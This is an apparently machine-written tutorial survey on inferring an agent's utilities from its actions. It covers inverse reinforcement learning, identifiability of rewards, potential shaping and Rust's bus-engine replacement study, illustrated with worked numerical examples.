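# How far an agent's utilities can be inferred from its actions, and what a regression predictor recovers

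## The problem: actions are seen, rewards are not

Economists, statisticians and computer scientists all try to infer what an agent values from what it does. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. An observer can record its choices but cannot see its utility, which is how much it values the outcomes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists some everyday cases in which the decisions are recorded but the rewards are not: a labour economist watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher uses physicians' treatment decisions to infer how they weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer watches expert pilots fly a helicopter.

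Economists and computer scientists both study how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Economists call this dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that the two groups separately developed much the same mathematics. Both start from a model called the Markov decision process.

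### An angler and a pond

Take an angler who goes to the same small pond every morning. The pond is in one of two states, full of fish or low, and she has two possible actions, to fish or to wait. Fishing leaves the pond low the next morning, and waiting lets it refill. An observer on the bank sees all of this. The observer does not see the reward, a number for how much the angler values that morning's outcome. The reward need not follow the weight of the catch, since she may like sitting by the water or dislike gutting small fish. Suppose that the numbers are these:

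| State | Action | Next morning | Reward (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Fish | Low | 4 |
| Full | Wait | Full | 0 |
| Low | Fish | Low | 1 |
| Low | Wait | Full | 0 |

The last column is the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state and action. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rule for what happens next, the reward function, a starting state and a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The next state is usually random (waiting might refill the pond four mornings in five), but this example makes it certain to keep the arithmetic short. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give the general version, in which the reward may also depend on the state the agent reaches, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation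 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

A policy gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. An episode is one recorded run, a sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.5 and a full pond at the start, four mornings of fish, wait, fish, wait have a return of 4 + 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0 = 5, while fishing on all four has a return of 4 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 4.875. Some papers, such as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), add up rewards over episodes of fixed length without discounting, which would give totals of 8 and 7.

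The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state on under a given policy. If the angler forever fishes when the pond is full and waits when it is low, the two values satisfy V(full) = 4 + 0.5 V(low) and V(low) = 0 + 0.5 V(full), so V(full) = 16/3 and V(low) = 8/3. Fishing a low pond once and then going back to this policy would return 1 + 0.5 × 8/3 = 7/3, which is less than 8/3, so waiting is better.

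A less patient angler, with the same rewards but a discount factor γ below one third, does best by fishing every morning. An angler with γ = 0.5 who valued a small catch at 2 would also fish every morning, so an observer who sees only their actions could not tell the two apart.

### Three kinds of data

The simplest record contains only states and actions. From it an observer can count how often the angler fishes in each state, which gives her policy in the states she visits, and can also estimate how the pond responds. That is enough to imitate her, and as Rawat and Rust point out, imitation doesn't require assuming that her choices are good ones. Inferring her rewards does require such an assumption, in the form of a behaviour model. This is an assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and the observer uses it to work back from the policy to the rewards. The extra work is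 useful when circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want under the existing tax, and then computed what they would do under others.

Some records are labelled with rewards or returns. If the log gives each morning's reward, the observer can fill in the table's hidden column for every state and action that occurs. If it gives only each episode's return, each episode supplies one equation in the unknown rewards. The two four-morning episodes, with returns of 5 and 4.875, give two equations in three unknowns, so the observer needs more episodes with different sequences of states and actions. The observer can also use labelled episodes to fit a predictor of reward from behaviour, then apply it to agents with no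 recorded rewards.

The label can also be a judgement that one outcome is better than another. The angler might say that she preferred the first four mornings to the second four. Taken at face value, this gives an inequality between two returns. Lazzati and Metelli treat the inequality as a constraint that rules out every reward function that violates it, and they treat demonstrations in the same way. The reward functions that satisfy a constraint make up its feasible set, and an observer with several kinds of data keeps only those that satisfy every constraint.

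### What regression recovers

Regression fits a rule that predicts a number (the label) from other information (the inputs). The usual score is squared error, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the label, averaged over the examples.

Suppose a second angler has an identical pond and cares one fifth as much about every outcome, so her rewards are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Dividing every reward by five doesn't change the ranking of actions, so she behaves exactly like the first. Both put a money figure on their mornings, and the observer collects five labelled episodes. All five run fish, wait, fish, wait, with returns of 5, 5 and 5 for the first angler and 1 and 1 for the second. Since the inputs are identical, the predictor must give the same number for all five. Predicting 5 gives a mean squared error of 6.4, and predicting 3 gives 4. Predicting the average, 3.4, gives the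 lowest possible error, 3.84.

*Regression* (Shalizi, 2024) shows that the mean squared error of a guess m equals (mean − m)² plus the variance of the labels. Only the first term depends on m, so the best guess is the mean. The same argument applies separately to each value of the inputs, so the best predictor gives the conditional mean, which is the average label among examples with the same inputs. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that this holds even if the labels don't follow a bell curve. The result does depend on using squared error. Under absolute error, the best single guess for 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 would be their median, 5, instead of their mean, 3.4.

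With enough data, a regression predictor approaches the conditional mean. When the inputs take only a few values, the observer can average the labels for each value, and those averages converge. When the inputs vary continuously, hardly any two examples share the same input, so the method has to interpolate, and whether it converges depends on how well it suits the data. Shalizi adds that the argument doesn't require the inputs to cause the label. This matters here because the regression predicts rewards from behaviour, even though the rewards cause the behaviour.

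The remaining error of 3.84 is the variance of the labels. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025), a monograph on one family of regression methods, classes this variance as irreducible noise, but it is irreducible only for these inputs. In the example, it comes from a difference between two anglers, and it vanishes if the inputs include an identity feature that marks who was fishing. The predictor can then give 5 for one angler and 1 for the other. The monograph also covers labels that are only 0 or 1, such as answers to "was the first episode better?" The conditional mean is then a probability, the share of "yes" answers among examples with the same inputs.

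### Identification and sampling error

The predictor's 3.4 can be wrong in two ways. The first is sampling error. Suppose three fifths of all such episodes come from the first angler, so that 3.4 is the true long-run average. Another sample of five could easily have averaged 4.2 or 2.6. The typical error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes, about 0.88 for five episodes and 0.09 for five hundred, and it approaches zero with more data of the same kind. The second error is that 3.4 is 1.6 less than what the first angler's mornings are worth to her. This gap would remain after five million episodes, because the two anglers behave identically and the predictor relies on behaviour alone.

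The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, made this distinction and named the second difficulty. In his example, statisticians see only a market's prices and quantities. Each observation satisfies both a supply equation and a demand equation, so it also satisfies any weighted mixture of the two. Koopmans imagined a prankster who presents such a mixture as the supply equation. If the mixture has the form the model prescribes, no number of observations will expose him. Knowing which variables belong in each equation can sometimes reveal a false one. If rainfall affects supply but does not belong in the demand equation, then a demand equation with some supply mixed in would contain rainfall, which would show that it is false. A supply equation with some demand mixed in could still go undetected.

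A quantity is identified when unlimited data of the given kind, under the stated assumptions, leave only one value it could have. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, surveys more than two dozen variants of the term and stresses that identification always needs a model, since the answer depends partly on assumptions about how the data arose. Identification also comes before estimation, because no method is guaranteed to converge on the true value of a quantity that is not identified. Manski (2026), in his *Acceptance speech* for a BBVA Foundation award, complained that researchers measure and report the imprecision that disappears in large samples but assume away the identification problem. His own work looks for bounds, the range of answers that credible assumptions allow.

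The pond example gives such a bound. Suppose the observer knows everything in the table except the reward for fishing a low pond, and also knows that the angler discounts at 0.5 and always takes the best action. She waits when the pond is low. Waiting is worth 8/3 and fishing is worth the unknown reward plus 4/3, so the unknown reward can be at most 4/3. It could be 1, or −3 if she hates small fish. Watching her for ten more years would not narrow this range, but a single morning on which she fished a low pond, labelled with its reward, would reveal the value.

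Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity about rewards harmless when every reward function consistent with the data leads to the same result in the intended application. Rewards of 1 and −3 predict the angler's actions at this pond equally well. In a drought, when waiting no longer refills the pond, an angler with a reward of 1 would fish the low pond, but one with a reward of −3 would not.

### When the agent sometimes picks the worse action

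Real agents seldom do the same thing every time. Economists explain this, according to Rawat and Rust, by saying that the agent knows things the observer does not. For example, if an angler's back is sore on some mornings, her choices look erratic to an observer who doesn't know this, even if she always does what is best for her. The most common way to allow for this inconsistency is to assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value of an action is the return it leads to if the agent chooses optimally afterwards. β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect optimisation.

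In the low pond, waiting is worth 8/3 and fishing 7/3. With β = 3 the exponents are 8 and 7, and the probability of waiting is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁷) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

She waits on 73% of mornings and fishes on the other 27%. When the pond is full, the difference in value between the two actions is eight times as large, and she takes the worse one about three times in ten thousand.

The agent's occasional mistakes help an observer infer the missing reward. An observer who knows that β is 3, and has watched long enough to be sure of the 73%, can use the formula to work out that the two actions differ in value by 1/3. If the rest of the table is known, the missing reward must then be 1. Had it been −3, the agent would have fished a low pond about twice in a million mornings. A perfect optimiser would have acted the same way in both cases, so the observer could not have told them apart. The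 inference still depends on knowing β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. The choices alone therefore cannot separate strong preferences from steady judgement.

The maximum causal entropy policy, a close relative of this rule, replaces the optimal value of later choices with a softened value that averages over what the agent might do next. Kang proves that, when the scales match, this policy gives the same choice probabilities as the economists' model with private shocks that follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve). An observer therefore could not tell from any record of states and actions which explanation of the randomness was right.

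Judgements are often modelled in the same way. The probability of preferring one episode to another is then 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in return)), which is 59% for returns of 5 and 4.875 with β = 3. If β is known, exact probabilities for every pair determine every difference in return. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a paper on learning from human feedback, explains that they therefore determine every return up to one added constant. A judge who never erred would reveal only the order of the returns. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy judgements depends on unlimited data and on the noise having exactly this form, conditions that human judgements rarely meet.

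### Three questions

How much do actions alone reveal about an agent's utilities, and how much of the answer comes from the assumed behaviour model? What does a predictor trained on reward-labelled examples add, given that it approaches an average over everyone who behaved alike? What changes when the predictor's input also identifies the agent? For the two anglers, actions alone cannot separate utilities of 5 and 1. A predictor trained on both gives 3.4, and adding the angler's identity recovers the 5 and the 1. This requires reward labels from each angler, but observers often have no labels for the person whose utilities they most want to know.

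## What a fully known policy reveals about the reward

Suppose an observer has watched an agent long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state, and also knows how the environment responds. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), trace the question of what such an observer can infer about the reward to Rudolf Kalman and Thomas Sargent. Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost it minimises, and Sargent in 1978 studied a version of the question for firms' demand for labour.

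Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 and recognised then that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell set out the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, modelling how humans and animals learn and giving an artificial agent a reward to pursue. They also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a policy does.

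### The inequalities behind an optimal policy

Ng and Russell began with an agent that always takes a best action and a reward that depends only on the state. Take a world with two states, A and B. The action "stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "move" takes it to the other state. The agent always heads for A, so it stays in A and moves in B. The values of the two states are then

V(A) = R(A) + γV(A) and V(B) = R(B) + γV(A).

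The agent collects the present state's reward whichever action it takes, so its choice depends only on which state comes next. Going to A is optimal exactly when V(A) ≥ V(B). Subtracting B's value equation from A's gives V(A) − V(B) = R(A) − R(B), so the agent's whole policy reveals only that R(A) is at least R(B).

With more states, the same steps give one inequality for each state and each rejected action. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives them from the condition that no single change of action can improve on the policy. In matrix form they read

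(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the rewards, P* contains the transition probabilities under the observed policy, and Pₐ contains those that would apply if the agent always took action a. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R gives the value of each state. The feasible reward set consists of every R that satisfies all the inequalities.

A reward of zero everywhere is always in that set because it makes the left-hand side zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). With zero or any other constant reward, all actions are equally good, so every policy is optimal. If the reward may also depend on the action, the observer can explain any deterministic policy with a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

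Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and they proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A linear program finds it quickly. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the method gives R(A) = 1 and R(B) = −1 in the two-state world. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 fit the agent's behaviour just as well, so the size of the gap comes from the method. Rawat and Rust also report the objection that such margin methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount.

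### The theorem for agents that choose with probabilities

The theorem concerns the entropy-regularised agent, which follows the maximum causal entropy policy of the previous section. Besides its reward, this agent receives a bonus for varying its actions, equal to λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). The entropy is zero when one action is certain and 0.693 when the agent chooses evenly between two actions. λ corresponds to 1/β in the earlier notation.

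Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and continuing optimally:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')],

where s' is the next state. In each state the agent picks the probabilities that maximise the average of Q plus the bonus. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each probability must be proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Putting those probabilities back into the expression gives the value of the state,

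V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

The sum in this formula is also the total by which the agent divides to make its probabilities add up to one. The policy is therefore

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q by its definition and rearranging gives the formula of Cao and colleagues:

**r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].**

Every reward that produces the policy must have this form. The observer knows λ, π, γ and the transition probabilities, but not V. By the other half of the theorem, V can be any function of the state. Suppose we choose any number V(s) for each state and compute r from the formula. Then r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] equals λ log π(a|s) + V(s), and substituting this into the equation for the value of a state gives V(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s). The probabilities sum to one, so the logarithm is zero and the chosen V solves the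 equation. Kang shows that this solution is unique, because each round of the value calculation multiplies the gap between two candidate value functions by at most γ. The chosen V is therefore the true value function for that reward, and the agent's policy is the observed one.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each state. The theorem also means that any policy that gives every action a positive probability has a reward that explains it, so a record from one environment can never show that the agent is not an entropy-regularised optimiser.

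According to Kang, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had already proved in 2002, for the equivalent economic model, that two rewards produce the same choices only when they differ in this way.

### Two rewards with one policy

Return to the two-state world with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose the agent takes each action half the time in both states. The term λ log π(a|s) is then −0.693 throughout. The observer may set V to zero in both states, or may set V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 0. For moving out of A, the second choice gives −0.693 + 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 9.307. The complete list is as follows:

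| State | Action | Reward if V = (0, 0) | Reward if V = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| A | Move | −0.693 | 9.307 |
| B | Stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| B | Move | −0.693 | −9.693 |

The first agent is indifferent to everything. Its reward of −0.693 per step exactly offsets the entropy bonus, so its values are zero. The second agent seems to have strong preferences, since it gains more than 9 by leaving A and loses almost 10 by coming back. But it behaves the same way, which we can check by adding the discounted value of the next state to each reward. In A, staying is worth 0.307 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.307, and moving is worth 9.307 + 0.9 × 0 = 9.307. In B, staying is worth −0.693 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.693, and moving is worth −9.693 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.693. Both actions tie in both states, so the second agent also chooses evenly. These totals also give the correct state values: log(2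 × e^9.307) is 10 for A, and log(2 × e^−0.693) is 0 for B.

The second reward adds V(s) at each step and subtracts 0.9V(s') for the next state. At the next step, V(s') is added as the value of the current state, discounted by 0.9, so the two terms cancel. Over an endless episode, only V of the starting state remains. An episode that starts in A is therefore worth 10 more under the second reward than under the first, and one that starts in B is worth the same under both. The agent's actions can't change these differences, so the second reward gives it no reason to act differently.

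This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. They proved that it preserves the optimal policies of agents that maximise perfectly. Other changes to the reward can also preserve these policies, because an optimal action only needs a value at least as high as those of the alternatives. For the entropy-regularised agent, once the environment and the discount factor are fixed, potential shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the policy the same.

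Some widely used methods choose among the possible rewards through an unstated assumption. Cao and colleagues observe that a common form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives each episode a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward. Compared with the formula above, this amounts to assuming that V is the same in every state, meaning that the agent ignores the future. Applied to the even-handed agent, this method would return the flat reward even if the agent had the other one.

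### Watching under a second discount factor

The formula cannot separate a reward collected now from the value of the state that follows. A change in how much the future counts pulls them apart. Suppose the agent keeps its rewards but now has γ = 0.5. (An experimenter could arrange this by ending the episode with a probability of 4/9 after every step, since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.)

With the flat reward, the agent still chooses evenly. With the other reward, the value equations now give V(A) ≈ 8.65 and V(B) ≈ −1.35. The gap between the states is still 10, but discounted by one step it is now 5 instead of 9. In A, moving brings 9 more immediately and gives up 5 in future value, a net advantage of 4. The agent therefore moves with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. In B, staying has the same advantage, so the agent stays 98% of the time. A dozen visits to A would be enough to tell which of the two rewards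 the agent has.

Ruling out one rival is easier than ruling out all of them. Suppose the agent chooses evenly at both discount factors. The first record allows any value function v and the second any value function w, but both must give the same reward:

v(s) − 0.9v(s') = w(s) − 0.5w(s').

For staying, this becomes 0.1v(s) = 0.5w(s), so w is one fifth of v in each state. For moving out of A, it becomes v(A) − 0.9v(B) = 0.2v(A) − 0.1v(B), which holds only if v(A) = v(B). A constant v adds the same amount to all four rewards, so the observer now knows the reward up to a constant. The observer cannot learn that constant from any record of actions. As Cao and colleagues note, learning it requires directly observing a reward or the value of at least one state.

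They prove the general result for two agents that share a reward function but differ in discount factor, transition probabilities or both. The result requires the pair of decision problems to be "value-distinguishing", meaning that if the two expressions above are equal for every state and action, at least one of v and w must be constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simpler version, in which identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one.

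Under this condition, either one reward fits both records, up to a constant, or none does, so the observer can use the records to test the model. In the two-state world, a difference in potential between A and B that raises the odds of moving in one state lowers them in the other. No fixed reward could therefore explain an agent that chose evenly at γ = 0.9 but moved 98% of the time in both states at γ = 0.5.

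### When a second environment does not help

The original condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix, the number of independent equations it contains. Each action adds a block of rows to the matrix, with I − γT for the two environments side by side, where T is the environment's transition matrix for that action. With n states the matrix has 2n columns, and the two records identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1.

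When only the discount factor changes, the test is simpler. The differences between a reference action's transition matrix and those of the other actions, stacked into one matrix, must have rank n − 1. In the two-state world, "stay" minus "move" gives the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have rank 1, as required. The condition means that, for any quantity that varies between states, the agent's choice of action affects the expected next value in at least one state. If both actions led to A or B with equal probability, the differences would all be zero, and changing the discount factor would not help identify the reward.

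A more common failure comes from anything the agent cannot influence. Suppose the angler of the previous section enjoys sunshine, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. Sunny mornings raise her reward, but she cannot make the next morning sunnier, so her enjoyment of sunshine never affects her choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that with such an exogenous variable, an observer cannot identify the reward, however many agents, environments or discount factors are observed. Their examples include wildfire management, stock markets and inventory problems with fluctuating customer demand. An observer who knows that the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features has a better chance, since a short list of features may leave the weather out. Rolland and colleagues also give a weaker condition under which two agents' records are enough to train an optimal agent for a third environment,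 even though the reward remains ambiguous.

A pair of records can also pass the test and still be of little use. If the discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.89 instead of to 0.5, the agent with the extreme reward moves out of A 52.5% of the time, and the observer has to tell this from 50%. The gap reaches two standard errors after about 1,600 visits to A. Cao and colleagues describe this as a problem of conditioning, which is how much small errors in the estimated policies grow when the observer solves for V. Rolland and colleagues add that the rank itself is very sensitive to small errors when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities.

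### Grouping rewards by the data they produce

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds on an earlier framework by Skalse and colleagues that can treat all these cases in the same way. The framework represents each kind of data as a function that maps a reward function to what the observer would see. Two rewards belong to the same group if they produce the same output, and these groups form the invariance partition of that kind of data. With unlimited data, the observer can learn which group contains the true reward, but not which reward in the group it is.

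For the entropy-regularised agent, two rewards belong to the same group, meaning they produce the same policy, exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues find the same groups for the Boltzmann-rational agent. A perfect optimiser's groups are larger because its policy reveals only inequalities between the values of actions. When an observer combines two records, the true reward must belong to both of the corresponding groups. A record under a second discount factor helps because it groups the rewards differently.

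Ambiguity is harmless, in the earlier sense, when all the rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same answer for the intended use. The two rewards in the table would work equally well for reproducing the agent's behaviour at γ = 0.9, but not for predicting it at γ = 0.5. Skalse and Abate make the related point that an engineer who wants to imitate a demonstrator can use a false reward if it helps, but someone who wants to know the demonstrator's motives cannot.

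Their analysis also lets the reward depend on the state in which the agent lands, which Ng and Russell, and Cao and colleagues, left out. This limits what a second environment can reveal about the reward. Suppose that half of all attempts to move now fail and leave the agent where it was, while γ remains 0.9. If the agent with the extreme reward gets its 9.307 for *trying* to leave A, whether or not it succeeds, it will now try 69% of the time, and the observer can tell it from the indifferent agent. If it instead gets 9.307 only on reaching B and 0.307 when it fails, with the rewards in B split in the same way, the shaping terms depend on where the agent actually lands, and they cancel as before. It then chooses evenly in this environment and in every other environment with the same discount factor. Two sets of transition probabilities can therefore identify the reward only if the observer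 assumes that the agent values the action itself, independently of its result. Changing the discount factor would still let the observer tell the two agents apart.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the behaviour model and the values of λ and γ. A later section covers the case where the observer does not know how the agent turns rewards into actions.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

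An observer with only one record can still narrow down the reward by making an assumption about it. Economists usually assume that one action in each state has a known reward, which fixes V. Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, staying in A and moving out of A must then have the same reward, which forces V(A) = V(B) and leaves only the constant undetermined. Rolland and colleagues note that this assumption works under the same rank condition as their result for two discount factors. The assumption can also be false. An agent that stays 70% of the time in both states cannot have a reward that depends only on the state, because if it preferred A, it would be less inclined to stay in B.

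A known deadline also helps if the reward function stays the same over time. At the last decision, the agent has no future to consider, so its action probabilities directly reveal the differences in reward between actions. The agent with the extreme reward would leave A 99.99% of the time on its last move. The decision before that shows how much more one state is worth than the other, and in the two-state world these two decisions identify the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kuno Kim and co-authors, show that this does not work everywhere. If the agent must alternate between two groups of states, adding c to each reward in the first group and subtracting c/γ from each in the second does not change its choices.

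When rewards can change over time, the ambiguity returns at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) therefore look for the simplest explanation. Their first method works backwards from the deadline, finds the longest stretch that a single reward function can explain, and then begins a new stretch. They prove that this gives the fewest possible reward changes, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Their second method looks for rewards built from as few features as possible, a harder problem that they solve approximately. In small grid worlds, the recovered rewards were accurate and carried over to new settings.

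These methods narrow down the reward only as far as the assumption does. Several reward sequences may tie for the fewest changes, and if an agent's tastes drift a little each day, its actual rewards need not resemble the simplest sequence. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a more modest aim. It uses a least-squares rule to choose one reward from the feasible set, then studies how well an observer can estimate that reward from demonstrations. Another option is to average over the set, as discussed later in connection with regression.

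### How many demonstrations it takes

Real observers have to estimate the policy from a limited number of episodes. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of episodes, just as it does for a simple average. When the environment is deterministic and the model is correct, the error is roughly λd/n, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Unlike earlier guarantees for recovering the weights, theirs does not require the demonstrator to visit the whole state space.

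The result requires that no two sets of weights produce the same distribution of episodes (an identification condition). If this fails, more episodes determine only the combinations of weights that affect behaviour. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights instead. Even when the condition holds, the theorem's error measure counts an error in the weights according to how strongly it affects the agent's behaviour. So two rewards that produce nearly the same actions, like the two in the table at a discount factor of 0.89, can still take a very large number of episodes to tell apart.

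## Bus engines and road routes: inferring utilities from field data

Observers in the field never know an agent's exact policy. They have only a limited log of its decisions and must choose a behaviour model themselves. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models the decisions of one man, Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Economists have often reused the study as an example of dynamic discrete choice, in which an agent repeatedly picks from a short list of options and each choice affects the situations it will face later.

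### When to replace an engine

Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings for 162 buses from 1974 to 1985, along with a diary of repairs. Rust fitted his model to the 104 newest buses, which supplied 8,156 monthly decisions and 60 engine replacements.

The state is the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine and pays that month's operating cost, or pays to replace it, which resets the mileage to zero. The operating cost, c(x) at mileage x, includes maintenance, fuel and insurance, plus whatever Zurcher thought breakdowns cost the company in lost passengers and goodwill. Rust had no figures for the separate items, so he could estimate only their sum.

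If mileage were all that mattered, the best rule would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher replaced one engine at 82,400 miles and another at 387,300. Rust could have added random errors to the rule, but that would describe a manager who works out the best decision and then departs from it at random. He assumed instead that Zurcher knew things that the log left out. A driver might have reported that a bus was running smoothly, or the workshop might have had no free bay. These unobserved shocks, ε₀ and ε₁, enter the month's reward:

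- Keep: −c(x) + ε₀
- Replace: −RC − c(0) + ε₁

RC is the cost of a replacement. Rust assumed that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent from month to month. The probability of a replacement is then

P(replace at mileage x) = 1 / (1 + exp(D(x))),

where D(x) is how much more keeping the engine is worth than replacing it, counting future costs but leaving out the shocks. With a new engine, both choices lead to the same future, so D equals RC.

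The likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the whole log. It is the product, over all months, of the probability of Zurcher's choice at that month's mileage and the probability of the next odometer reading. Rust's program searched for the costs that make the log most probable by trying one set after another. For each set, it solved Zurcher's decision problem, then computed the choice probabilities and the likelihood. Each trial took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

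The choices reveal costs only in units set by the spread of the shocks. Zurcher also supplied the average cost of a replacement in dollars, which let Rust convert the units. With an operating cost that rises in a straight line, he found:

| | Newer buses (1979–83) | Older buses (1975) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost in model units | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| Replacement cost in dollars | $9,499 | $7,513 |
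| Rise in monthly operating cost per 5,000 miles | $3.75 | $1.70 |

The coefficient printed for the newer buses gives about $3.90 instead of Rust's $3.75, and its standard error is more than a third as large as the coefficient. Using Rust's figure, a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs $225 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine. This would explain why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles sooner on average, even though each replacement cost about 25% more.

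An older bus with a new engine has a monthly replacement probability of 1/(1 + e^10.1), or about one in 24,000. At 450,000 miles, the probability is still only about 7%.

### What Rust assumed

The log did not supply everything the model needed. Rust had to assume the following:

| Assumption | What it buys |
|---|---|
| The monthly discount factor is 0.9999 | A way to separate present costs from future ones |
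| Shocks are Gumbel and independent | A simple formula for the choice probabilities |
| Operating cost follows a simple curve | One or a few numbers to estimate instead of one per mileage band |
| Replacement costs the same at every mileage, and c(0) is zero | A single answer where the choices allow many |
| Zurcher knows the true odds of each month's mileage | Beliefs that Rust can estimate from the odometers |

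The estimated running costs depend heavily on the discount factor. Rust also fitted a discount factor of zero, which describes a manager who ignores the future and replaces an engine only when this month's running costs are high enough to justify it. Converted to dollars in the same way, the estimates for the newer buses then imply that monthly costs rise by about $126 for every 5,000 miles on the engine, so an engine with 300,000 miles would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than a new one.

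The patient model fitted the data better than the impatient one for the newer buses (p = 0.03), and slightly less clearly for the older ones (p = 0.053). Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected discrepancies in how the data had been processed and found essentially the same p-values. But the test depends on the assumption that running costs follow a straight line with mileage. For the newer buses, the patient model's advantage in log-likelihood is 2.4 with a straight line and 0.1 with a cubic curve. If each mileage band can have its own cost, the advantage disappears, because the costs can then make an impatient manager behave exactly like a patient one. Rust concluded that the choices alone cannot identify the discount factor. He used outside knowledge of buses to rule out a discount factor of zero, because it implied implausible running costs.

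The choices did not settle the shape of the cost curve either. A cubic and a quadratic curve fitted the log about equally well, but beyond 300,000 miles, which few engines passed, the cubic made the replacement probability climb steeply while the quadratic made it fall. Rust showed Zurcher the competing predictions and asked which looked most like his own behaviour. Zurcher chose those from the straight-line and square-root costs, which level off at 7 or 8% a month.

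Rust could partly test the remaining assumptions. If the shocks are independent, last month's decision should not help predict this month's once the mileage is known. The data were consistent with this for the older buses (p = 0.15) but not for the newer ones (p = 0.004), perhaps because of lasting differences between buses. The model also treats each month's mileage as independent of the month before, but the raw odometer readings show that busy months tend to follow busy months. If Zurcher knew this, his expectations differed from those in the model.

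An observer who already knows the reward can use the same method to estimate beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gains 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This assumption let them infer what servers believed about their chances with each kind of serve, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs.

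### Fixing the reward of one option

To settle the ambiguity described in the previous section, economists assume the reward of one action, called the reference option or anchor action. Rust's reference option is replacing the engine, which he assumed costs the same whatever the old engine's mileage.

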